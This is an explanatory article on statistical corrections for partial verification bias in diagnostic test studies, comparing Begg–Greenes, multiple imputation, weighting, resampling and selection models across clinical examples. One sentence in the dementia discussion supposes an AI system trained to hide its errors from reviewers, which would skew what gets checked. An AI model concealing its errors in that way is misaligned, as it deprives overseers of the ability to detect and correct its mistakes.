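Harel and Zhou proposed multiple imputation to correct for verification bias in 2006 and concluded that it was better than Begg–Greenes. They said that Begg–Greenes underestimates sensitivity and overestimates specificity even if doctors choose at random whom to verify among patients with the same test result. This was surprising because Begg and Greenes designed their method for those conditions, under which it gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. Hanley and colleagues disputed the claim in 2007. *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited* (de Groot, Janssen and colleagues, 2008) then showed that the two methods give similar results and traced the reported difference to a computational error.

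Later simulations support de Groot and colleagues. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) simulated patients whose true status was known, and verified 80% of those who tested positive and 40% of those who tested negative. They varied the sensitivity, specificity, share of ill patients and study size across 24 settings, and simulated 500 studies in each. In every setting where 40% of patients were ill, the average sensitivity estimated by Begg–Greenes was within 0.8 percentage points of the truth, and the average from multiple imputation was within 1.1. Weighting matched Begg–Greenes to the third decimal place in all 24 settings, as it must algebraically.

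All the corrections did badly in one set of simulations, which had 200 patients, 10% of them ill, and a true sensitivity of 90%. The average sensitivity estimate was 83% to 84% with Begg–Greenes and 78% to 80% with multiple imputation.

Much of this error probably arises because Arifin and Yusof discarded every simulated data set with an empty cell in the two-by-two table. A study with 20 ill patients and a sensitivity of 90% has on average two missed cases, of which 0.8 are verified. About 45% of such studies would therefore have no verified missed case, and their corrected sensitivity would be 100%. Discarding them raises the average number of verified missed cases from 0.8 to 1.45. After weighting, these count as 3.6 missed cases against 18 detected ones, which gives a sensitivity of 83% and matches the simulation's result for Begg–Greenes. The naive estimate, at about 91%, looked better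 than any correction in this setting because its usual upward bias happened to cancel the downward bias from discarding data sets.

The discarding doesn't explain why multiple imputation gave an even lower estimate, which Arifin and Yusof call unexpected. The skew in the redrawn disease rates could explain it, since that skew is strongest when the fewest missed cases are verified. With 1,000 patients, Begg–Greenes came within 0.1 points of the true 90%, and multiple imputation came within 1.3 points.

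The choice between the two methods is therefore mostly practical. Day and colleagues describe a later comparison by de Groot's group, which took patients who had all had the reference standard for deep vein clots and deleted some of those results according to various rules. Alonzo reports that the two methods again gave similar results when the rule was simple. De Groot's group recommended multiple imputation when the rule is complicated or unknown. That method can include many recorded traits without a new formula for each case, and standard software can run it. But if the rule depends on something nobody recorded, multiple imputation fails in the same way as Begg–Greenes.

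### Resampling the verified patients

Another group of methods uses the weights to build new data sets. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, bootstrapped the verified patients, giving those with larger weights a greater chance of selection. A thallium patient with a normal scan would be nearly nine times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with an abnormal scan. The new data set has roughly the right mix of patients, so the researcher can apply any ordinary formula to it.

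Each redrawn data set was only as large as the verified subset, and the estimates were less precise than those of older methods. The 2025 paper introduces scaled resampling, which draws as many patients as the whole study had, counting the unverified ones. It also introduces a balanced version, which draws equal numbers of ill and healthy patients so that sensitivity is estimated from a larger group of ill patients. The results below, in percentage points, are for simulated studies of 1,000 patients in which 10% were ill, the true sensitivity was 60% and the true specificity was 90%.

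| Method | Bias in sensitivity | Standard error of sensitivity | Standard error of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone verified | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Naive estimate | +14.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Begg–Greenes, or weighting | +0.1 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Multiple imputation | −0.7 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Older bootstrap (2022) | +0.4 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Scaled resampling | +0.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Scaled and balanced resampling | 0.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

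Arifin and Yusof conclude that their new methods outperform the older bootstrap and are comparable to the other corrections. The new methods are more precise than the older bootstrap, but calling them comparable to the other corrections is generous, because both had larger standard errors than Begg–Greenes for sensitivity and specificity in all 24 settings. Resampling can't be expected to do better, since extra copies of a verified patient contain no new information about the unverified ones. Its advantage is that researchers can use the completed data set for other analyses. The balanced version loses part of this advantage because it changes the share of ill patients, which makes the predictive values wrong.

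The paper also applies the methods to a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. The naive sensitivity was 79%, and every correction lowered it to between 28% and 29%. The confidence intervals differed more than the estimates, at 13% to 45% for Begg–Greenes and 18% to 55% for weighting. The two estimates are algebraically the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers calculated the intervals, not from one method modeling the disease and the other the checking, as Arifin and Yusof suggest it might. They used a symmetric formula for Begg–Greenes and bootstrapping for weighting. Since only seven of the biopsied patients with a negative result had cancer, the lopsided bootstrap interval is probably more realistic.

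### Needle samples from breast tumours

A correction can also make an estimate worse. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) studied a test in which a doctor draws cells from a breast tumour through a thin needle and a specialist examines them under a microscope. The data cover 1,820 tumours seen at a French cancer centre between 2004 and 2007. The reference standard was histology, the examination of a piece of tissue, but most tumours with a negative needle result had 18 months of follow-up with breast imaging instead.

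| Needle result | Histology: cancer | Histology: no cancer | Follow-up: cancer | Follow-up: no cancer | Lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 803 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Negative | 24 | 115 | 1 | 471 | 160 |

If histology and follow-up both count as verification, the test detected 815 of 840 cancers, a sensitivity of 97%. When El Chamieh and colleagues counted only histology as verification and applied the Begg–Greenes correction, the sensitivity fell to 86%. Multiple imputation gave 87%. They regard the 97% figure as the biased one.

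The table suggests that Begg–Greenes overestimates the number of missed cancers. Histology found cancer in 24 of 139 tumours with a negative needle result, or 17%. Begg–Greenes applies this rate to the 632 other negative tumours and so adds 109 missed cancers. But 472 of the 632 had follow-up. At a rate of 17%, about 81 of them should have been cancers, and follow-up found one. Imaging misses some cancers, but El Chamieh and colleagues assumed that follow-up detects about 85% of them, so it should have found nearly 70.

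It is much more likely that the tumours sent for histology were the suspicious ones. Doctors at the centre ordered histology if the physical examination, the imaging or the needle result was worrying, so they usually needed some other reason to order it when the needle result was negative. If the follow-up results are roughly right, the only large uncertainty is how many of the 160 negative tumours lost to follow-up were cancerous. The sensitivity is about 97% if cancer was as rare in those as in the tumours with follow-up, and about 94% if it was as common as in the tumours with histology. Both figures are well above the corrected 86%.

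The multiple imputation included the imaging score, tumour size and patient age, yet it moved the estimate by only one point. The recorded data evidently didn't capture what the doctors relied on. El Chamieh and colleagues had no access to the physical examination findings, which may have been part of what the doctors used.

These figures also leave out 154 tumours, most of them cancers, for which the needle result was "suspect" rather than positive or negative. If a suspect result in a patient with cancer counts as a miss, the sensitivity is 85% even without correcting for verification bias. How a study treats unclear results can therefore matter as much as how it treats unverified patients.

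### Three screening tests for prostate cancer

In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, a prostate screening study by Day and colleagues, correction changed the specificities much more than the sensitivities. The Begg–Greenes method raised the specificity of ultrasound from 49% to 78% and that of PSA from 81% to 92%. The sensitivity of ultrasound stayed at 56%, and that of PSA fell from 38% to 36%. Multiple imputation gave specificities that differed from these by less than a percentage point and sensitivities up to three points lower. Day and colleagues treat the similar results as support for both methods, and recommend multiple imputation because it is easier to extend to several tests.

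The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same 166 biopsies. Only one of those was from a man with three negative tests. If inferences from the biopsies are wrong for the other 220 men with three negative tests, both methods' results would be affected.

Multiple imputation with Firth's correction gave exactly the naive sensitivity for all three tests, because it assigned significant cancer to none of the 237 men without a biopsy. Seventeen of those men had tested positive on at least one test before they withdrew. About one in ten of the biopsied men with a positive test had significant cancer, so random draws should have produced one or two cases in a typical round of imputation. The absence of any cases in a hundred rounds suggests that the analysis rounded each probability to zero instead of drawing at random.

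The sensitivities depend almost entirely on how many of the 220 men had significant cancer. Begg–Greenes estimates 18 significant cancers in the whole study, of which MRI detected about 16, a sensitivity of 88%. If five of the 220 men had significant cancer, the total would be 23 and MRI's sensitivity would be about 69%.

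## What happens when almost no test-negative cases are checked?

Every correction described so far scales up the missed cases that the reference standard found. If it found only one or two, the result of a single biopsy can determine whether the test looks good or poor. Cronin and Vickers show this with their example of 500 people by varying only the number of cancers among the 40 who had a normal image and a biopsy.

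| Cancers found in the 40 biopsies | Estimated cancers among all 400 people with normal images | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Finding one cancer instead of two raises the sensitivity by ten points, although only one person in 500 has a different diagnosis. Cronin and Vickers argue that no robust method should behave like this. The problem comes more from the data than from the method, because 40 biopsies provide very little information about a group in which cancer is uncommon.

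Chance alone often produces changes of this size. If 12.5% of people with normal images have cancer, 40 biopsies will find five cancers on average, but two or fewer about 11% of the time. Finding none is also weak evidence that the test misses no cancers. If 28 of the 400 people had cancer, a random sample of 40 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The corrected sensitivity would then be 100%, even though the true sensitivity was 70%.

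The usual margin of error barely reflects how few missed cases the estimate rests on. In the variance formula used for the thallium data, the term for missed cases, r₀/[s₀(s₀ + r₀)], grows without limit as the number of missed cases found, s₀, approaches zero. But the formula multiplies this term by [Se(1 − Se)]², which shrinks even faster as the sensitivity approaches 100%. The standard error in the imaging example is therefore about 11 points whether the biopsies find five cancers or one. With one cancer, the 95% interval runs from 65% to an impossible 109%, and with none, the formula divides by zero.

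### Five thousand simulated people

Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, in which the test result was a number. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher result than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The true AUC was 0.750.

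In the main version, 10% of people received the reference standard. The chance of verification depended only on the test result, rising from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of results to 34% in the highest. This made the data missing at random by construction, so the assumption behind the correction held exactly.

The researchers first drew five different verified subsets from the same 5,000 people. Of the 2,500 people with results below the median, 99 were ill. Each subset included 40 to 65 of these 2,500 people, and zero to four of the 99 who were ill. The five corrected AUCs were 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. Depending on the subset, the same test could look almost worthless or quite good. The doubly robust method of Alonzo and Pepe gave nearly the same five figures.

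In the lowest tenth of results, the corrected estimate is close to the truth when averaged over many studies, but not in any single study. This group contains 500 people, of whom six or seven are ill according to the simulation's settings, and a typical study verifies three of the 500. In about 96 studies out of 100, all three are healthy, and the corrected estimate is that nobody in the group is ill. In the other four, one of the three is ill, and the estimate is that a third of the group, or 167 people, are ill.

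Cronin and Vickers repeated the whole simulation 2,000 times for each of several patterns of verification:

| Who had the reference standard | Average AUC | Range of the middle 95% of estimates | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 10%, mostly with high results | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 30%, mostly with high results | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
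| 60%, mostly with high results | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 10%, spread almost evenly | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost nobody with a low result | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

With 10% verified in the pattern typical of screening, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, but they were spread over more than half of the range from an AUC of 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1.0 (a perfect test). Cronin and Vickers compare this precision to that of a study with only 100 patients, all of them verified. The estimates varied less for more accurate tests. In five runs with a true AUC of 0.900, they lay between 0.827 and 0.920. With a true AUC of 0.600, they lay between 0.284 and 0.754, and an AUC of 0.284 would mean that ill people usually have lower test results than healthy people.

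The 95% intervals failed so often because Cronin and Vickers calculated them by bootstrapping, which can only redraw patients already in the verified subset. If a study found no missed cases, none of the redrawn data sets will contain one, so all of them will give a sensitivity of 100%. If it found a single missed case, every missed case in the redrawn data will have that patient's test result. In both cases, the interval leaves out most of the real uncertainty.

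### Finding missed cases matters more than checking many people

For the last two rows of the table, Cronin and Vickers changed who was verified. When they spread the checks almost evenly, with a 6% chance of verification in the lowest tenth of results and 14% in the highest, 500 checks were about as informative as 1,500 checks concentrated on people with high results. The two patterns also found similar numbers of missed cases. Among people in the lowest fifth of results, the 500 even checks found at least one ill person in 75% of the simulated studies, compared with 59% for the 1,500 concentrated checks.

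The worst results in the table came from a pattern with 3,000 checks, almost all of them on people in the top 60%. In this pattern, 98% of the studies found nobody ill in the lowest fifth. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the number of false negatives found determines the value of a correction. This pattern exaggerates the point a little, because the chance of verification in the lowest fifth rounds to 0.0%. The correction therefore had almost nothing to scale up there, which probably explains why this is the only pattern with a noticeable average bias. The comparison between 500 even checks and 1,500 concentrated ones is better evidence for their conclusion.

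### Three published studies

Cronin and Vickers looked for the same weakness in three published studies that had used a correction. In the first, Dannecker and colleagues tested self-collected vaginal swabs for the DNA of human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Of the 435 women, 122 had the reference standard, colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, and the researchers concluded that the test was excellent. But colposcopy had found no cases that the HPV test missed, so any correction would have given 100%. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. The researchers gave no confidence interval, and bootstrapping could not have produced a useful one.

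The second study, by Punglia and colleagues, measured how well PSA detects prostate cancer. Only 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy, and the corrected AUC for men under 60 was 0.86. The published curves imply that no biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 with a PSA below 0.9 ng/ml. Cronin and Vickers put the size of this group at about 2,300 men. They roughly calculate that if a biopsy had found one cancer in this group, the sensitivity at that cutoff would have fallen from 100% to 80% and the AUC to about 0.78. Using a trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA level, they also estimate that well over 100 men in the group had cancer, so biopsies almost certainly found none only because of chance in which men had them.

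The correction was much steadier in the third study. Miller, Hodge and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity*, followed 14,273 patients who had a heart scan similar to the thallium scans described earlier. Of these patients, 1,853 went on to have angiography, and 95% of that group had abnormal scans. The naive sensitivity was 98%, and two correction methods lowered it to 65% and 67%. Fewer than 2% of the patients with normal scans had angiography, compared with 10% in the imaging example, but those 97 angiograms found 32 missed cases. Cronin and Vickers estimate that the corrected sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40.

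The published interval of 63% to 68% looks too narrow. Cronin and Vickers suspect that the bootstrap did not repeat the step in which the researchers chose variables for their model. The Begg–Greenes variance formula supports their suspicion, giving a margin of about ±6.5 points instead of ±2.5 with 32 missed cases among 97 angiograms.

### A few cases with very large weights

Each verified person with a normal image in the imaging example counts as 10 people, while each verified patient with a normal scan in the study by Miller and colleagues counts as about 70. The second estimate is steadier despite its larger weights because it rests on 32 missed cases instead of five. When missed cases are rare among those checked, the relative standard error of their estimated total is about 1/√s₀, where s₀ is the number of missed cases found. That is 100% of the estimate with one missed case, 45% with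 five and 18% with 32.

Large weights are routine in cardiology because doctors check so few patients with negative results. *Referral Bias in the Diagnostic Performance of Exercise Testing with Imaging* pooled ten studies with 16,799 patients. Doctors sent 2.3% of patients for angiography after a normal exercise test and 30.2% after an abnormal one, which gives weights of about 43 and 3. Correcting for this difference lowered the estimated sensitivity of exercise echocardiography from 85% to 33%.

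Statisticians often express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. It is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average. The 471 verified patients in the thallium data have an effective sample size of about 176.

Surveys have the same problem. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) describes the Horvitz–Thompson estimate as unbiased but highly variable. If a sample includes too many people from a group that is rarely sampled, their weights inflate the total, even if everyone in the population has the same outcome. Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this but adds a small bias. The corrected sensitivity is already a ratio of two weighted sums, so it has a small bias of this kind, but the bias is much smaller than the uncertainty. In simulations for *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address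 Partial Verification Bias* (2026), the bias in sensitivity averaged half a percentage point, while the 95% intervals were about 23 points wide on average.

In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran a published simulation 1,000 times, with 1,000 people in each run. In one run, a person whose outcome was observed had an estimated chance of being observed below 1 in 17,000, so that person counted as more than 17,000 people in a sample of 1,000. If the outcome had been illness and this person had been ill, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the share who were ill would have been over 1,700%. Robins and colleagues doubt that any scientist would justify publishing such a figure by saying that it is unbiased over repetitions of the study that will never take place.

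Doubly robust methods use the same weights and can fail in the same conditions. A regression model that predicts the outcome without weights may do better, but it has to extrapolate to people unlike those observed. In the original simulation, such a regression beat every doubly robust method its designers tried. When Robins and colleagues swapped the observed people with the unobserved ones, all of those methods beat the regression. Because a researcher with real data can't tell which situation applies, Robins and colleagues recommend either making no estimate or showing how much the estimate changes under different models.

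*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the variance of weighted estimates. These methods can help when recorded traits predict the outcome well, but researchers must find some missed cases before they can learn which traits predict them.

A cruder remedy is to cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can undo the correction. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* used weighting to estimate how often patients tested for respiratory viruses would have abnormal blood markers if doctors had measured the markers in everyone. For CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, weighting raised the estimate from 8.0% to 11.1%. Capping the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles lowered it to 8.6%, removing about four fifths of the correction. Doctors had measured BNP, a marker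 of heart failure, in only three of the 626 episodes of care where the estimated chance of measurement was below 1%.

### When a group has no verified case

If those three episodes had also gone unmeasured, the data would have contained no direct information about the other 623. When a group has no chance of verification, the positivity assumption fails and the group's weight would be 1 divided by 0. Verifying nobody is worse than verifying 40 people and finding none of them ill, which at least makes a high rate of disease unlikely.

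*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* distinguishes structural failures of positivity from those that happen by chance. The PET scan without a hotspot is a structural failure, which enrolling more patients can't fix. Chance failures become rarer as a study grows. If each member of a group has a 0.6% chance of being verified, a study with 100 such people has about a 55% chance of verifying none of them, while a study with 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance.

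Researchers can exclude the groups that nobody checked, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that this changes the quantity they are estimating. A PSA study that excluded men below 0.9 ng/ml would measure how well PSA works in the remaining men, not in everyone who is screened. Cronin and Vickers advise against giving corrected estimates for PSA levels at which no man has a biopsy.

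The other option is to bring in information from outside the study. Arifin and Yusof describe a Bayesian method by Hajivandi and colleagues for studies that verify nobody with a negative result. It needs only an estimate of how common the disease is among everyone tested, because

sensitivity = P(T+) × P(D | T+) / P(D).

In the imaging example, the study supplies the numerator for sensitivity by showing that about 67 of the 500 people have cancer and an abnormal image. If 15% of the 500 have cancer, the denominator is 75 and the sensitivity is 89%. If 25% do, the denominator is 125 and the sensitivity is 53%. Biopsies of people with abnormal images can't show how many of the 500 have cancer, so the sensitivity estimate is only as good as the outside figure for how common the cancer is.

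## What if cases go unchecked because of their true status?

Doctors don't know a patient's true status when they decide whether to order a biopsy or an angiogram, but they often have a suspicion. *Estimation of area under the ROC curve under nonignorable verification bias* (Yu and Park, 2018) notes that doctors send only a limited number of patients for verification, at their own discretion. *Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface* (To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari, 2016) describes two ways this can violate the missing-at-random assumption. Doctors may act directly on the disease they presume the patient has, or on unrecorded signs that accompany it.

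### An impression nobody wrote down

Suppose 1,000 people of the same age and sex test negative. Their doctors think 100 of them look unwell and refer half of these for the reference standard, but only 5% of the others.

| How the person looks | Total | Ill | Verified | Ill among verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwell | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Well | 900 | 20 | 45 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 95 | 21 |

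If the doctors had recorded how each person looked, a researcher could correct for each group separately and estimate the true number of missed cases, 40 + 20 = 60. Without that record, the Begg–Greenes correction applies the overall rate of 21/95 to everyone and gives an estimate of 221.

The doctors in this example never knew who was ill, and they chose at random among people who looked alike. They still verified 21 of the 60 ill people (35%) and only 74 of the 940 healthy ones (8%). An ill person was therefore 4.4 times as likely to be verified as a healthy person with the same test result and recorded traits.

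The condition itself can also make a case less likely to be checked. Zhou and Castelluccio (2003), in *Adjusting for Non-Ignorable Verification Bias in Clinical Studies for Alzheimer's Disease*, consider people who refuse a dementia assessment because they have dementia. Training that teaches an AI system to hide its errors from reviewers could have a similar effect. The verified subset then contains too few dementia cases or AI errors, and a correction that ignores this will underestimate how many the index test missed.

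### Five counts and seven unknowns

A table of results that includes no other patient traits has six cells. For each index test result, the cells show the number of patients verified as ill, verified as healthy and not verified. Once the total number of patients is known, five of these counts can vary freely.

A model that allows verification to depend on true status has seven unknowns:

- the share of patients who are ill (one)
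- the chance of a positive test for ill and for healthy patients (two)
- the chance of verification for each combination of test result and true status (four).

Five counts can't determine seven unknowns. The missing-at-random assumption removes two of the unknowns by giving ill and healthy patients with the same test result the same chance of verification. The remaining five then match the counts exactly, but so do infinitely many solutions in which ill patients are more or less likely to be verified than healthy patients with the same result. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the assumption, and a larger study would have the same problem.

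### Assuming how much likelier the ill are to be verified

Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes correction in 1993 by having the researcher supply the two missing numbers, which Arifin and Yusof give as the ratios k₁ and k₀. Among patients who tested positive, k₁ is the chance of verification for an ill patient divided by the chance for a healthy one. The ratio k₀ is the same for patients who tested negative.

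If ill patients with a negative test are twice as likely to be verified, each verified healthy patient stands for twice as many people as each verified ill one. The estimated number of ill patients among all the negatives is therefore

n₀ s₀ / (s₀ + k₀ r₀),

where n₀ is the number of patients who tested negative, and s₀ and r₀ are the numbers verified as ill and as healthy. The same formula with k₁ applies to the positives. When both ratios are 1, this is the Begg–Greenes correction.

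In the thallium data, angiography found disease in 5 of the 44 verified patients with normal scans, out of 1,265. With k₀ = 2, the estimated number of missed cases is 1,265 × 5/(5 + 78), or 76. With k₀ = 0.5, it is 1,265 × 5/(5 + 19.5), or 258. If the estimate for abnormal scans stays at 650 ill patients, the sensitivity is 89.5% in the first case and 71.6% in the second. Changing both ratios gives a wider range:

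| k₁ (abnormal scan) | k₀ (normal scan) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 89.5% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 71.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.6% | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 62.0% | 50.1% |

De Groot and colleagues warn that the predictive values are also unreliable when cases go unchecked because of their true status. The negative predictive value is 88.6% in the verified subset, but it is 94.0% if k₀ is 2 and 79.6% if k₀ is 0.5.

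Researchers rarely know the ratios, so Zhou's method takes a range for each and reports the resulting range of estimates. This is called a sensitivity analysis, a term unrelated to a test's sensitivity. The result is only as credible as the chosen range, and a range of 0.5 to 2 may be too narrow. In the French study of needle samples, among tumours with a negative needle result, cancers were about six times as likely as harmless tumours to go to histology, if the follow-up results are right and the tumours lost to follow-up were similar. A k₀ of 6 in the thallium data would raise the sensitivity to 96%, close to the naive 97.5%.

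### Limits that need no assumption

A researcher can calculate the most extreme results the counts allow without choosing any ratios. In the thallium data, 996 patients with abnormal scans and 1,221 with normal scans had no angiogram. Sensitivity is lowest if all 1,221 unverified patients with normal scans were ill and none of the 996 with abnormal scans were. It is highest if the reverse is true.

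| True status of the unverified patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with normal scans are ill | 195/1,421 = 13.7% | 39/1,267 = 3.1% |
| Only those with abnormal scans are ill | 1,191/1,196 = 99.6% | 1,260/1,492 = 84.5% |

These limits allow k₀ to be anywhere from 0.004 to 32. They assume the 2,688 patients are the whole population of interest, so they don't include sampling uncertainty.

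*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003), by Kosinski and Barnhart, considers every pair of sensitivity and specificity that is compatible with the counts. They call the set of these pairs the test ignorance region. They regard most sensitivity analyses as local, because those start from a fitted model and vary its assumptions a little. Alonzo gives the formulas for the global version. The researcher calculates sensitivity and specificity for every possible combination of the number of ill people among the unverified positives and the number among the unverified negatives, then plots the results. The thallium data have 997 × 1,222 combinations, or about 1.2 million.

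The plot shows more than the two separate ranges because only some combinations of sensitivity and specificity are possible. For example, if the thallium scan has a sensitivity of 82%, its specificity must be between about 50% and 81%.

The region can also rule out an estimate. The naive figures for the thallium scan are a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. Such a scan would be abnormal in 97.5% of ill people and 85.6% of healthy people, so between 85.6% and 97.5% of all patients would have abnormal scans, whatever the share who are ill, but only 53% did. Alonzo plots the region for the stress echocardiography study and likewise finds that the naive estimate lies outside it and the Begg–Greenes estimate inside. The Begg–Greenes estimate always lies inside because it comes from one possible way of dividing the unverified patients into ill and healthy, so its position is not evidence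 that it is right.

A weak assumption can raise the lower limits on sensitivity and specificity without any claim about how doctors chose patients. If the thallium scan is no worse than chance, ill people are at least as likely as healthy people to have an abnormal scan. The overall share of abnormal scans, 53%, must then lie between the rate in healthy people and the rate in ill people. The sensitivity is therefore at least 53%, up from 13.7%, and the specificity at least 47%, up from 3.1%.

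### A model of who gets checked

Kosinski and Barnhart also proposed a method that gives a single estimate. It is a selection model, which describes the disease and the decision to verify together. With D for disease, T for the index test, V for verification and X for recorded traits, it splits their joint probability into three parts:

P(D, T, V | X) = P(D | X) × P(T | D, X) × P(V | D, T, X).

One model uses separate logistic regressions for the risk of disease, the accuracy of the test and the decision to verify. The regression for verification includes true status as a predictor, and missing at random is the special case in which that predictor's coefficient is zero.

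Since the true status of unverified patients is unknown, the researcher fits the regressions with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Arifin and Yusof describe the steps:

1. Replace each unverified patient with two copies, one ill and one healthy. Verified patients remain single and have a weight of 1.
2. Fit the three regressions to all the rows, using the current weights.
3. Use the fitted equations to calculate how probable it is that each unverified patient is ill. This becomes the weight of the ill copy, and the healthy copy has the rest.
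4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coefficients barely change.

The second regression gives the sensitivity and specificity. When they include no other traits, Arifin and Yusof get a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 64.4% for the thallium scan. The positive predictive value rises from 45.7% to 65.5%, and the negative predictive value falls from 88.6% to 70.2%.

### What fixes the answer for the thallium scan

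The data did not determine those results, even though they look like a correction for selection by true status. The source code in Arifin's *Functions for internal use by other functions* shows that, when the user supplies no other traits, the third regression has one coefficient for the scan result and one for true status, with no interaction between them. This assumes that disease multiplies the odds of verification by the same factor whatever the scan result. The assumption reduces the seven unknowns to six, but there are only five counts. Any value of the factor reproduces the table exactly, so the algorithm cannot use the fit to choose between values.

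The starting weights determine how many unverified patients the algorithm counts as ill. The code gives every copy a weight of 1, so at the start each unverified patient counts equally as ill and as healthy. After the first round, exactly half of the 2,217 unverified patients, or 1,108.5, count as ill. Later rounds can move ill patients between the normal and abnormal scans, but they can't change that total. This is because the third regression has a coefficient for true status, so each refit makes the expected number of verified ill patients equal to the actual number, 200. Consistent with this, the published estimates imply 200 + 1,108.5 ill patients, or 48.7% of the total.

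Other starting points would have led to other answers, all of which fit the data equally well:

| Share of unverified patients counted as ill at the start | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 82.6% | 58.6% |
| One half | 71.3% | 64.5% |
| Three quarters | 59.3% | 61.4% |

The middle row differs slightly from the published figures, probably because the algorithm stopped just before it had fully settled.

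The published solution also implies that, among patients with abnormal scans, doctors sent only 21% of the ill ones for angiography but 47% of the healthy ones, which would be odd. The confidence interval for sensitivity does not reveal this problem. It runs from 62% to 80%, narrower than the Begg–Greenes interval of 68% to 93%, although the selection model is supposed to assume less. Bootstrapping resamples the verified patients but restarts from the same weights each time, so every repetition counts half of the unverified patients as ill.

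Alonzo states that such models need several tests or recorded traits. Arifin and Yusof's second analysis adds age, in two groups. That gives ten free counts for nine unknowns, so the model can in principle have a single best solution. The estimates hardly change, at 71.3% and 64.6%, but the interval for sensitivity widens to 51% to 89%, and the interval for the negative predictive value runs from 9% to 93%. The fitted share of ill patients is 48.8%, almost the same as the algorithm's starting value without age, which may mean that it stopped too early. The selection model is still this function's default in version 0.3.1 of the software, which Arifin released in October 2025, according to RDocumentation's *acc_em*. A user who supplies only test results and diagnoses could easily mistake the starting weights for a finding.

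### How extra traits seem to solve the problem

To Duc and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can have a unique solution when the test result is a number. The proof relies on the assumption that the log odds of disease and the log odds of verification each follow a straight line as the test result rises. If true status also affects verification, the log odds of disease among verified patients will not follow a straight line. They will be furthest from the line for the whole group at test results where doctors verify few people, and close to it where doctors verify nearly everyone. Under the model, this bend is evidence of selection by true status.

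But disease risk might bend in the same way for biological reasons, and data from verified patients alone can't show which explanation is right. Alonzo notes that researchers can test the missing-at-random assumption by checking whether the coefficient for true status is zero. The test is valid only if the equations have the right form. Zhou and Castelluccio acknowledge the same weakness in their model, whose estimate of selection depends on an unverifiable assumption about the model's form.

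In one study, investigators screened older people for dementia in Indianapolis and in Ibadan, Nigeria. They chose whom to assess by screening score and age, but some of those chosen refused or were too frail. For people aged 75 or over in Indianapolis, the estimated area under the ROC curve for a new screening test was 0.87 if verification was missing at random. It was 0.69 under a selection model, which allowed the chance of assessment to depend on whether a person had dementia. In Ibadan, the selection model raised the estimated area. In both cities, the model estimated that dementia lowered the odds of assessment by a factor of about 17.

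The Indianapolis figure deserves some suspicion. The new test put 436 people in its best category, and the investigators assessed 51 of them and found no dementia. Yet the fitted coefficients imply about 75 cases among the other 385. Zhou and Castelluccio had added 0.3 to each count to avoid computational problems from empty cells, and the model turned these added fractions into dozens of missed cases. They found that other small constants did not change their results, but by this they may mean their main conclusion, that the two screening tests they compared did not differ significantly.

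They also report that the model fits the data well. A good fit is little help in deciding which assumption is right, because a missing-at-random model with a separate verification rate for each combination of scores would fit perfectly.

### What a prior contributes

Bayesian methods replace fixed assumptions with prior distributions, which give the plausibility of each value before the researcher sees the data. Arifin and Yusof describe several such methods for when verification depends on true status. Martinez and colleagues put priors on Zhou's two ratios, while Buzoianu and Kadane put them on the coefficients of Kosinski and Barnhart's regressions. Pennello offers a fully general model and two simpler ones, each with its own priors.

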